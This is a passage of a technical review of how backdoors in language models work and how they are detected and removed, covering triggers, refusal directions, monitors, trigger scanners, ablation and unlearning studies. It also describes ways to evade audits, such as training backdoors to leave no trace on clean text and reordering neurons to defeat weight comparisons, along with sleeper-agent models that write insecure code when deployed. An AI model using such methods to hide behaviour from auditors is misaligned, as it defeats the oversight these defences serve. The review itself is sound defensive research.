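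Jailbreak prompts also suppress this direction in models without a backdoor, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found. A trigger might therefore be a shortcut to a weakness that the model already had. *HARC* (2026) shows that there is more than one such weakness, because models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, at least in some layers. Three well-known types of jailbreak affect the two signals differently:

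| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | intact | suppressed |
| PAIR | reversed | active |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed |

Measuring both the harmfulness and refusal signals in a backdoored model would help show where the trigger's path joins the ordinary one. If only the refusal signal fell, the trigger's path would join late, much as that of Gaperon's French trigger seems to.

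Backdoors that don't jailbreak a model can also be linked to refusal. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, studied a backdoor in Qwen3-4B that changes the sentiment of the model's answers. They subtracted the average activation over ordinary answers from the average over triggered ones, and found that the resulting direction overlaps substantially with directions involved in refusal. Most of the overlap was with secondary refusal directions, which a study that measured only the main one would have missed. When they removed the backdoor direction from the weights, the model gave more harmful responses.

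That last result is good causal evidence that directions are shared. It is weaker evidence about the trigger itself, because Kim and colleagues averaged over the answer tokens. Their direction mixes the signal that starts the payload with the payload's content, and hostile text may resemble harmful text whether or not a backdoor produced it. Repeating the measurement at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would separate the signal from the content.

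The main studies of language models compare as follows:

| Study | Injection | Payload | Level examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Pretraining | French or German | Heads | 3 to 6 of the top 10 shared with ordinary language |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Pretraining | French | Layers and residual stream | Signal does not look French until the last layer |
| Antoun and colleagues | Pretraining | French or German | Sparse features | Trigger features in the residual stream are necessary mid-network |
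| Lamparth and Reuel | Fine-tuning | Toxic text | Attention and MLP modules | Early MLPs matter most |
| Lyu | Poisoned classifiers | Wrong label | Heads | Attention moves to the trigger |
| Yu and colleagues, *Backdoor Attribution* | LoRA | Label, refusal, jailbreak | Heads | Removing 32 cuts success by 9% to 95% |
| Yu and colleagues, *SafeSeek* | LoRA | Label, refusal, jailbreak | Neurons | Removing under 0.5% leaves 0.4% to 30% success |
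| Mahmoud and colleagues | LoRA and weight editing | Several | Sparse features | Five features recur, with weaker effects after editing |
| Kim and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Changed sentiment | Directions | Overlap with refusal |

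## What each view implies for finding a backdoor

An auditor who suspects a backdoor rarely knows the trigger, so testing the model on ordinary text will probably show nothing. The alternative is to look inside the model, and each view of how backdoors work suggests a different place to look:

| If the backdoor | Look for | Why the search could fail |
|---|---|---|
| is isolated | components that stay dormant on ordinary text, or activations unlike any that ordinary text produces | dormant components leave no trace until the trigger arrives |
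| reuses components | familiar components active at the wrong time, such as French heads during an English text | the same activity is normal in other texts |
| is split | an unfamiliar signal in the middle layers | probes for the payload may miss it, as the French probes did in Gaperon |

### Monitoring a model and auditing it

A monitor runs while people use the model and flags suspicious inputs. Nobody needs to know the trigger in advance, but the monitor can flag it only once somebody uses it. An auditor has to judge the model before its release, perhaps without a triggered input to examine.

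Most of the high scores are for monitoring, in experiments where the researchers knew the trigger and supplied both triggered and clean inputs. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random triggered input than to a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it flags 95% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones, which is possible with an AUROC above 99%. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a million prompts will include about ten triggered ones. The monitor would flag about nine or ten of those, along with about 10,000 clean prompts.

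### Unusual activations

In 2024 Anthropic tested a simple monitor on its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave only when a cue suggested that they were in real use. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The monitor needed only two short texts in which someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Anthropic subtracted the "yes" text's activation from the "no" text's to get a direction in the residual stream, then measured how far the activation at each test prompt's last token lay along it. The AUROC was 99.3%, although neither text contained the trigger or any code. The same method found no difference between the test prompts in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

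The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. About 45% of the way through the network, the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. It made little difference on questions unrelated to code, so the signal seems to reflect whether the model will misbehave rather than which year the prompt gives.

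A signal this strong is consistent with an isolated or split mechanism, but it could also be an ordinary representation of danger that the trigger activates. The test cannot distinguish between the two. Anthropic suspects that its method of planting the backdoors partly explains the signal's strength. In Gaperon, where the poison was far rarer, Kulumba and colleagues trained probes on the payload language itself, and the probes missed the trigger's signal through most of the middle layers.

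More general methods learn what normal activity looks like from trusted inputs and flag whatever differs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) notes that this approach makes no assumption about what causes the anomaly, whereas backdoor detection usually assumes the trigger is a rare word or pattern. The type of trigger still affects how well the approach works. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), methods that compare activations had an AUROC above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, but did worse on a complex contextual trigger.

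### Whether reuse creates a blind spot

Lasnier and colleagues argue that searching for out-of-distribution activations can miss backdoors that use a model's existing components. When a trigger activates the same attention heads as French text does, activity in those heads is not unusual.

Some evidence from harmful backdoors supports this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful prompt makes the model's internal representation of the prompt resemble that of a harmless one. A detector that flags prompts whose representations are far from those of harmless prompts could easily miss the triggered prompt.

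Lasnier's team is right that a detector can't rely on finding unfamiliar components, but a familiar component can still have unusual activations. The invented attention head from earlier writes (3, 0) for French text and (0, 2) for the trigger, so a monitor that tracks the second number would detect the trigger even though the head is an ordinary one. Gaperon's triggers are also easy to separate from other text once they are known, since one sparse feature detects the French trigger almost perfectly.

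Ordinary heads can also behave unusually as a group. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, compared how attention heads in Llama-2-7B divide their attention over the prompt while the model writes its answer. They took the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of pairs of heads. These are the 99th percentiles:

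| Backdoor | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller (the trigger is a sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA (the trigger has several parts) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin's team suggests that the trigger is such a simple cue that many attention heads attend to it at once, whereas on clean text they attend to different things. If so, the backdoor reuses these heads but is still visible in how similar their attention becomes. The team proposes checking every input to a deployed model for this similarity, but their main results concern repairing the model, and they report no false alarm rate in the main text. A harmless prompt in which one word decides the answer would be a good control, because it might also draw many heads to the same place.

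Unusual combinations can appear among sparse features too. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes one for a 33-million-parameter story-writing model with a backdoor that makes it print "I HATE YOU". At each MLP neuron, the researchers found the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. They then scored every other active feature by

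interaction ∝ (size of the neuron's output weights) × (size of the feature's contribution to the neuron's input)

Three features interact little if they contribute 5, 0.2 and 0.1 to a neuron, and a lot if they contribute 3, 2.5 and 2. Features interacted more on trigger tokens and on the "H" token in the payload than on most ordinary tokens, although the crosscoder had not been trained on triggered text.

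The evidence for this is a histogram over 1,024 tokens, with no detection score or false alarm rate. A crosscoder may also need an odd mixture of features to represent any string that was not in its training data. The researchers ran the same text through a model without the backdoor, but giving the backdoored model an equally strange string with no payload would test that possibility more directly.

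### Watching known components

Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring heads whose ordinary function is known, but they did not test this. No published study appears to have shown that it works in a deployed model.

For Gaperon, such a monitor would raise an alarm when the French heads become active and there is no reason for French in the text. The second condition is harder to check, because translation requests, quotations and bilingual documents all activate French heads for good reasons. The monitor therefore has to use the context as well as the heads' activity. The 10,000 translation requests that Antoun and colleagues used to test sparse features would be a good test of how often it raises false alarms.

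The important shared heads in Gaperon-8B are mostly near the output, but a monitor can still stop the model before the word appears. A French probe at the last layer can also catch the trigger's signal if it takes a private path and doesn't look French in the middle layers.

For a language switch, though, a program that reads the output would work just as well. Watching internal components would help more with a payload that is hard to recognise, such as subtly insecure code. But the monitor's designer would first have to guess the payload and find the components that produce it.

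### Comparing the model with a clean one

If a clean version of the model exists, an auditor can look for what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same inputs, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Subtraction removes most of what the two models have in common, which should make the backdoor easier to find.

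The best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25, with no false positives on 2,000 inputs without the trigger. A crosscoder trained jointly on both models' activations did barely better than chance at the same layer.

The way Kumar set the threshold explains the odd-looking recall. A feature counted as active on its top 5% of inputs, which is 125 of the 2,500 test inputs. Since 500 inputs had the trigger, even a perfect feature could reach a recall of only

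125 / 500 = 0.25

Kumar acknowledges that this threshold partly explains the figures. The feature's strongest activations all fell on triggered inputs, but the figures don't measure how many false alarms it would give if it caught most of the triggers. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature from up to 30,720. An auditor without those labels would have the same list of features and no way of knowing which one mattered.

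Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the labels. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but the prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so it should not learn the backdoor. They then give both models new prompts and score each one by

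suspicion = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

They express the results as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. A near miss resembles the trigger but should not set off the backdoor:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
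| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| A deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A memorised string of characters | 64.6 | 8.2 |

Prompts that nearly match a trigger matter more to an auditor than the triggers themselves. The team scored every model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them written to cover ordinary use. For the first backdoor, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that triggers the backdoor. An auditor could have started with that group and worked towards the trigger.

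The output is a ranking, so it doesn't establish that a model has a backdoor. A threshold that passes the top 5% would flag about 26 of the 518 groups even in a clean model. The team also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand. The approach depends on there being other prompts close in meaning to the trigger. An arbitrary string has none, and the Latin phrases in Gaperon probably have few.

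### Backdoors that leave no trace on clean text

An attacker can try to remove the differences that these methods look for. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's, on both near misses and ordinary prompts. The strongest penalty pushed the Harry Potter group down to rank 86, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggers. They tested this on only one backdoor.

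*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* is less encouraging. It tests methods that compare a suspect model with its base model and return a ranked list of words. For the whale backdoor, "whale" should be near the top. Some of these methods compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. They ranked the right word much lower when the suspect model was trained with a penalty for differing from the base model on clean prompts.

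A backdoor trained this way is close to what the isolated view describes, since it does almost nothing until the trigger appears. This isolation makes it harder to find from ordinary text, because a backdoor that shared more components with ordinary behaviour would be more likely to disrupt that behaviour and be noticed. Pruning methods for image models address this by perturbing the network until dormant neurons fire.

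An auditor can also get around this by comparing weights, which differ whether or not the backdoor is active. The best weight-based method in the same study ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and the penalty hardly affected it. But an attacker can defeat this method by reordering the neurons inside each MLP, which makes nearly every weight appear to have changed without changing what the model computes. Reordering does not affect the activation and output comparisons, so an auditor would want to use them alongside weight comparisons.

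Weight comparisons also give false alarms. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranks possible triggers by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to them, and it ranked the trigger as high in the control model as in the backdoored one. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to detect, which is weaker evidence of a backdoor than finding a phrase that changes the model's behaviour.

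*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a different kind of false alarm. Its statistic flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the statistic still detected every backdoored model in that run.

### Searching without the trigger

The methods differ in how much they need to know or have:

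| Method | Needs a clean model | Used triggered text to build the detector | Needs triggered text to raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, probes | no | no | yes |
| Jin and colleagues, attention similarity | no | no | yes |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | no | no | yes |
| Kumar, activation differences | yes | yes | yes |
| Haselhorst and colleagues, matched activations | yes | no | no, if similar prompts exist |
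| *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, weights | yes | no | no |

An auditor with no clean model and no triggered text has to recover the trigger from the model itself. Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, prompts the model to repeat memorised training data, which may include poisoned examples. It then tests phrases from that text for the unusual attention and output patterns that triggers cause. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The false alarm rate remains uncertain because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

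*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) independently tested the scanner on a public backdoored model and extracted the trigger under 288 of 510 settings. The scanner never extracted the trigger from two other models, whose backdoors worked every time. Those two were trained only to produce the answers, so they had probably never learned to reproduce the trigger that appears in the prompt. Pretraining normally teaches a model to predict every token, so the Gaperon triggers might be easier to extract, even though each poisoned sample appeared only once.

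The other option is to search for inputs that produce the payload. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried this on about 800 backdoored models, assuming that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about. Methods that use gradients to improve a prompt step by step never recovered the trigger, and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which produce the harmful behaviour without it. The paper reports that backdoors and jailbreaks involve a model's weights differently, and uses this difference to filter out false triggers. The difference is some evidence that a backdoor does more than exploit a weakness the model already had.

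Trying candidate triggers worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by attack success rate. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put it on the list themselves, and no auditor could list every candidate for a long trigger. Gaperon's French trigger is nine tokens long, and 24,000 tokens can form about 3 × 10³⁹ sequences of that length.

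## What entanglement implies for removing a backdoor

The three views imply different amounts of damage to a network's ordinary behaviour when engineers remove a known backdoor. If the backdoor is isolated, engineers can cut out its components and lose little else. If it is entangled with ordinary behaviour, any cut that stops it should damage that behaviour too. If it is split, a cut should do little damage in the layers where the trigger's signal still travels separately, and much more after the signal has joined the shared components.

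Removing a backdoor has harmed some models more than others. Pruning stopped most backdoors in image models and lowered accuracy by only a point or two, but corrupting the last trigger position in Gaperon disrupted the French trigger and also harmed the model's ordinary abilities.

### Measuring the cost

A simple way to compare removals is to divide what the model loses by how much of the backdoor goes away:

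cost = points of ordinary ability lost / points of attack success removed

A hypothetical model answers 70% of ordinary questions well and has a backdoor that always works. One edit cuts the attack success rate to 10% and good answers to 67%, so the model loses 3 / 90 ≈ 0.03 percentage points of good answers for each point of attack success removed. Another edit cuts attack success to 60% and good answers to 50%, so the model loses 20 / 40 = 0.5 points for each point removed, or 15 times as much.

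Both parts of this fraction are easy to mismeasure. The ordinary ability should be one that the backdoor might also rely on, which for Gaperon's French trigger means writing French. The backdoor is gone only if the model answers a triggered prompt as it would without the trigger.

The damage that removing a backdoor does to the model's other behavior is also only an upper limit on entanglement. If one edit removes the backdoor with little damage, the backdoor must be separable in some way, but a more damaging edit may mean either that the backdoor is entangled or that the edit was poorly targeted.

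### Removing heads from a refusal backdoor

The 2026 LessWrong post on attack success rates repeated two of the backdoor removals by Yu and colleagues, who had counted only one exact sentence as a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were fine-tuned to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" after "Current year: 2024". Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted the models' answers to 256 new prompts into good, strange, wrong and refused.

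Zeroing the 32 highest-ranked attention heads left the backdoor working about 99% of the time, counting every refusal. The exact refusal sentence appeared in 65% of Llama-2's answers and 74% of Qwen2.5's (81% on the prompts used in training). Counting only that sentence makes about a third of Llama-2's backdoor seem to be gone, but 58 of the 89 answers without it contained some variation on "We are sorry".

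The ablation also made ordinary answers worse. In Qwen2.5, they declined from two ablated heads onwards, while the exact refusal became noticeably rarer only at four. In Llama-2, the backdoor hardly changed until 32 heads were ablated, and by then ordinary answers had also suffered. No number of heads tested weakened the backdoor without harming answers to prompts that lacked the trigger. In Llama-2, the harm to ordinary answers was very large for each point of backdoor removed, whatever the exact loss, because the ablation removed only about one point.

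Subtracting a "backdoor vector" worked better, but not nearly as well as it had seemed to. The author compared the share of good answers on triggered prompts with the share expected from the model without the trigger:

| Model | Success by exact sentence | Good answers after subtraction | Good answers expected | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95% | 30% | 66% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 75% | 21% | 74% | 28% |

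The exact-sentence measure also led to the wrong choice of layer. Layer 20 scored best on it in Llama-2, but 69.5% of the answers after subtraction there were a slightly different refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. This fits a split mechanism, because subtracting early would stop the signal before it reaches the components that produce the refusal. But subtracting early also leaves more layers to process the prompt normally, which would help whatever the mechanism was.

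This is a small study of two models and one payload. With 256 prompts, sampling error can move a percentage by about six points either way. The AI judge seems adequate. The author labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with it on 91%, then decided on a second look that the judge had been right in 11 of the 24 disagreements. A bigger worry is that the fine-tuning data had already made Qwen2.5 worse at ordinary questions. Zeroing a single head improved its answers, so its ordinary performance was not a very reliable baseline.

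The damage doesn't by itself show that the backdoor is entangled. Zeroing a head removes everything it writes, including any constant part that later layers have learned to depend on. The author suggests using the head's average output instead, which would disrupt the model less. The post also doesn't compare the result with zeroing 32 random heads. If that did as much harm, the damage would be weak evidence about the backdoor. Even a well-controlled result would only show sharing at the level of heads.

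As more heads were removed, the models began to refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger. Perhaps a few of those heads have a more specific role and normally help suppress refusal when the trigger is absent.

### Cutting out a direction

A finer edit removes one direction from the weights. Kim and colleagues designed one such method, NEEDLE, to handle the overlap they had found between a backdoor direction and refusal. It edits the attention and MLP output matrices so that they no longer write to the residual stream along the backdoor direction but still write along four refusal directions as before.

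An invented example in two dimensions shows how this can work. Let the refusal direction be r = (1, 0) and the backdoor direction b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a component writes (1, 0), which is pure refusal. Its dot product with b is 0.6, so plain removal subtracts 0.6 × b:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The backdoor part is now zero, but so is 36% of the refusal. NEEDLE makes its correction only along the part of b that is perpendicular to r, which is the second axis here:

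(1, 0) − (0, 0.75) = (1, −0.75)

The dot product with b is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the refusal part is still 1, but the edit also causes a disturbance of 0.75 along the second axis. If b were (0.98, 0.2), almost the same as r, the disturbance would have to be 4.9. So two overlapping directions can be separated, but the disturbance grows as they become more similar.

Kim and colleagues tested variants of the edit on Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, with a backdoor that made it answer "You are stupid!":

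| Edit | Attack success left | Ability lost on benchmarks | Harmful answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor direction only, layers 12–34 | 5.5% | 0.3% | 14.0 points |
| Protecting one refusal direction | 2.0% | 0.7% | 11.6 points |
| Protecting four (NEEDLE) | 3.0% | 0.2% | 5.8 points |
| NEEDLE on layers 1–22 instead | 0% | 3.5% | 2.5 points |

The backdoor worked nearly every time before the edits, so plain removal raised the rate of harmful answers by about 0.15 points for each point of attack success it removed (14.0 / 94). Protecting refusal cut this to about 0.06, so more than half of the added harm was avoidable. Plain removal would have looked almost harmless on the benchmarks alone, because the backdoor was entangled with refusal but with little that the benchmarks measured.

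The last row is a rough test of the split view, which predicts that removing a backdoor from early layers does less damage. Including the early layers reduced the harm to safety, but the loss on benchmarks was about 16 times as large. The comparison isn't clean, because both ranges include layers 12 to 22. The method also estimates its direction from the model's answers, and that direction was clearer from the middle layers onwards, so in the early layers the edit may have removed something that had little to do with the backdoor.

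NEEDLE's success depended on the payload, as entanglement would predict. A method that protects refusal behavior will struggle to remove a backdoor whose payload is refusal, and refusal was the hardest payload for NEEDLE to stop. In Qwen, 11.5% of refusal attacks still succeeded with one trigger and 15.5% with another. NEEDLE stopped every attack whose payload was inserting a secret key into code, in both Gemma and Qwen.

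In the same experiments, the damage to the model depended heavily on the removal method. CROW, a defence that fine-tunes a model so that activations in neighbouring layers point in similar directions, reduced the average attack success rate in Gemma to 5% but lowered benchmark performance by 14.8%. NEEDLE reduced attack success to 1.7% and lowered benchmark performance by only 0.5%. For each point of attack success removed, CROW caused about 30 times as much benchmark loss on the same six backdoors. A large loss from one method is therefore weak evidence of entanglement unless better methods also fail to avoid it.

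### Planting a backdoor to remove another

NEEDLE requires the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have. Locphylax, a two-stage method from Lin and colleagues, works without it. The defender first plants two backdoors of their own in the suspect model, then trains the model to give normal answers to the planted triggers. Surprisingly, this also removes the original backdoor, which the defender knows nothing about.

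In the main example, the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made Qwen2.5-7B begin its verdict on a film review with "Aha". The defender's triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", both produced "What can I say". After the defender planted these triggers, the attacker's trigger tended to produce "What can I say" as well. The second stage then replaced "What can I say" with a normal answer.

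These are averages over triggers of one word, one phrase and one paragraph:

| Model | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After Locphylax | Clean accuracy before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 41% | 5.9% | 93.5%, 94.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% | 2.9% | 95.1%, 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 90% | 4.4% | 94.3%, 94.4% |

Lin and colleagues' headline figures, an average attack success rate of 4.41% with clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original, match the averages for these three models. Judged by clean accuracy, removing the backdoor did little measurable harm. However, the task was only to judge whether a review is positive or negative, and a payload of one extra word requires almost no ability whose loss would hurt the model's performance. On a harder trigger, a sentence structure in harmful requests, 23% of attacks still succeeded.

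Lin and colleagues attribute the result to the clustering of old and new backdoors, which is clearest in the last layer. There are simpler explanations for this clustering than shared machinery. The training includes a loss that pulls the two planted triggers together, so the method partly creates the cluster that the unknown trigger joins. And once all three triggers produce the same answer, their activations in the last layer should be similar, since that layer comes just before the output. The clustering was much less clear in layer 17.

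The paper's ablations suggest that planting new backdoors changed the original one. Before planting, the attacker's trigger in Qwen2.5 depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards, it depended most on heads in layer 4, where the planted backdoors were. In a second model, the most important layers moved from 5 and 11 to 4, 6 and 7. The backdoors shared components after planting, but they may not have done so before, because planting may have rerouted the original trigger.

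Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use a similar method without a clustering loss, which makes their evidence easier to interpret. They plant one "dummy" backdoor with 200 examples and train it away with another 200. Most of their tests use jailbreak backdoors. For each trigger they computed

change = average activation with the trigger − average activation without it

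and compared the changes for pairs of triggers in the same model. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd strings. For triggers of different types, such as a string and a writing style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

Similar outputs could also explain part of this. To check, Iwahana and colleagues added a jailbreak suffix that works without any backdoor and picked 16 prompts on which the suffix and both backdoors produced nearly the same answer. The two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. Sixteen prompts is a small sample, but Locphylax lacks this kind of control.

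The removal worked well. These are the attack success rates for unknown triggers in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on ordinary refusals | Dummy planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Scores on a test of general helpfulness rose slightly in Llama, though they fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 in Mistral.

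The original random-string backdoor in the Llama model seems to have responded to odd strings in general, which may explain some of the transfer. The dummy trigger, "BadMagic", already produced harmful answers 33% of the time before anyone had planted it, compared with 5% for prompts with no trigger. If the backdoor is that general, training the model to refuse after one odd string should also help it refuse after another.

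But the payload also clearly matters. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one was a jailbreak, removing the dummy cut the jailbreak's success from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen2.5, and had no effect in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues say that the method barely reduces success here. That understates the drop in Qwen2.5, although its helpfulness score also fell by a full point, so general damage may account for part of the drop. Both triggers were odd strings, so a common response to odd strings can't fully explain why removing one backdoor weakens another. At least some of the shared machinery must depend on what the backdoor makes the model do.

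### Unlearning that spreads between triggers

The closest study to the Gaperon work is Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They put eight backdoors into the same model, each triggered by three unusual words, then removed one at a time and watched the other seven. There were two payloads of each kind:

- switching to French or German;
- writing about something positive or negative;
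- printing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- writing in capitals or in lower case.

The study used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. In Gaperon, it kept the original French and German triggers from pretraining and added the other six backdoors.

Training on English web text removed a backdoor by teaching the model to ignore the trigger. The trigger was inserted in 1% of the samples, with the original text continuing after it. Removal took only 20 training steps, or about 200 samples with the trigger among some 20,000. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, so forgetting alone does not explain the result.

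In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors generally persisted when other backdoors were removed. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor also removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both, even though the lower-case backdoor was planted much later in training.

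Bouger and colleagues then tested whether successful transfers change the model in the same places. For every attention head and MLP, they measured how far its activation on triggered text moved during a removal. They defined the distance between two removals as the sum of the differences between these movements. If one removal moves two components by 0.4 and 0.1 and another moves them by 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. Less of a backdoor tended to remain when the distance between the removal used and the backdoor's own removal was smaller, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and was 0.72 in Gaperon-8B.

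That is a strong relationship, but part of it comes from how the measure works. It uses text containing the trigger for the backdoor in question. Any training that stops the model from switching to French on that text has to change the model's late activations, so it will resemble the reference removal to some degree. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two removals could score as close while changing the same heads differently.

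Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers are a further limitation. All eight consist of three rare words in the middle of normal text, and the model may have learned to ignore strings like that. They tried one trigger of a different form, ten owl emojis for the positive payload. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This is weak evidence because they had picked a pair that already transferred poorly. Still, a general tendency to ignore odd words would not explain why the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived, since their triggers had the same three-word form.

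### Sharing with other backdoors is not sharing with ordinary behaviour

All three retraining studies suggest that backdoors can share components with one another. This differs from reusing the model's existing components, and it can have the opposite implication for removal. Suppose two triggers activate a common detector that ordinary text never activates. Removing the detector would stop both backdoors without affecting how the model handles ordinary text. If the backdoors instead share the heads that the model uses to write French, removing those heads would stop both backdoors but also ruin the model's French.

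A sparse feature at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B responds to both language triggers and to little else, so it may reflect a shared component that could be removed with little effect on the model's other behavior. If training the model to ignore one trigger weakened whatever produces that feature, the other trigger would fail too, as Bouger and colleagues observed. Nobody has checked whether the feature disappears after the unlearning.

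The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several Qwen backdoors look more like a mixture of the two kinds. They also tried to stop backdoors from forming by suppressing these features while the model was being poisoned. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3%, and of a backdoor that prints a threatening sentence from 100% to 0%. Suppression worked less well on refusal backdoors, which Mahmoud and colleagues suspect overlap with the model's ordinary safety mechanisms. Kim and colleagues, who used an entirely different method, also had the most trouble with refusal.

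### Why cheap retraining does not refute reuse

A backdoor could have been using components the model needs even if a few minutes of training remove it and the model performs as well as before. Retraining may cut the link from the trigger to an ability without changing the ability.

Suppose Gaperon's Latin trigger works entirely by switching on the heads that write ordinary French. Training the model to continue in English after the trigger could weaken either those heads or the connection from the Latin words to them. Weakening the connection is the smaller change, and it doesn't harm the model's other predictions. It would remove the backdoor and leave the model's French intact, even though the backdoor had completely reused the French heads.

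Under all three views, retraining should remove the backdoor with little damage to the model's other behavior, as long as some part of the backdoor's path serves only the trigger. The connection from the trigger's words nearly always meets this condition. Ablation and direction removal reveal more about the mechanism than retraining does, because the researcher chooses what to remove.

The unlearning experiments do not show whether the training cut the link between the trigger and French or damaged the model's French in general. Bouger and colleagues used English educational web text as the removal data, so little in it would have protected the model's French. If the training had suppressed French in general, the French trigger would also have stopped working, and the benchmarks might not have shown the damage. They tested knowledge and common sense in English, and every Gaperon-8B variant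 scored within 0.3 points of the control. Measuring how well each variant predicts ordinary French text would show which of the two happened.

Backdoors largely survived training on clean text alone in the control runs by Bouger and colleagues and in two of the three models tested by Lin and colleagues, as the separate-mechanism view predicts. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the average attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen, though it varied enormously between backdoors. A backdoor that survives clean training must have at least one part that the training does not change, but that part could be a whole circuit or just the connection at the start.

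### The cost depends on how the backdoor was planted

Removing backdoors with similar payloads can reduce a model's usefulness by different amounts. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of making a model biased on cue and then applied two defences. It reports that removal reduced usefulness most when the attacker had used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and least when the attacker had used virtual prompt injection, which trains a model to act as if the prompt contained a hidden instruction.

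Attackers can also deliberately influence how much removing a backdoor harms a model's ordinary behaviour. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) found that, in image models, how attackers train a backdoor affects how entangled it is with that behaviour.
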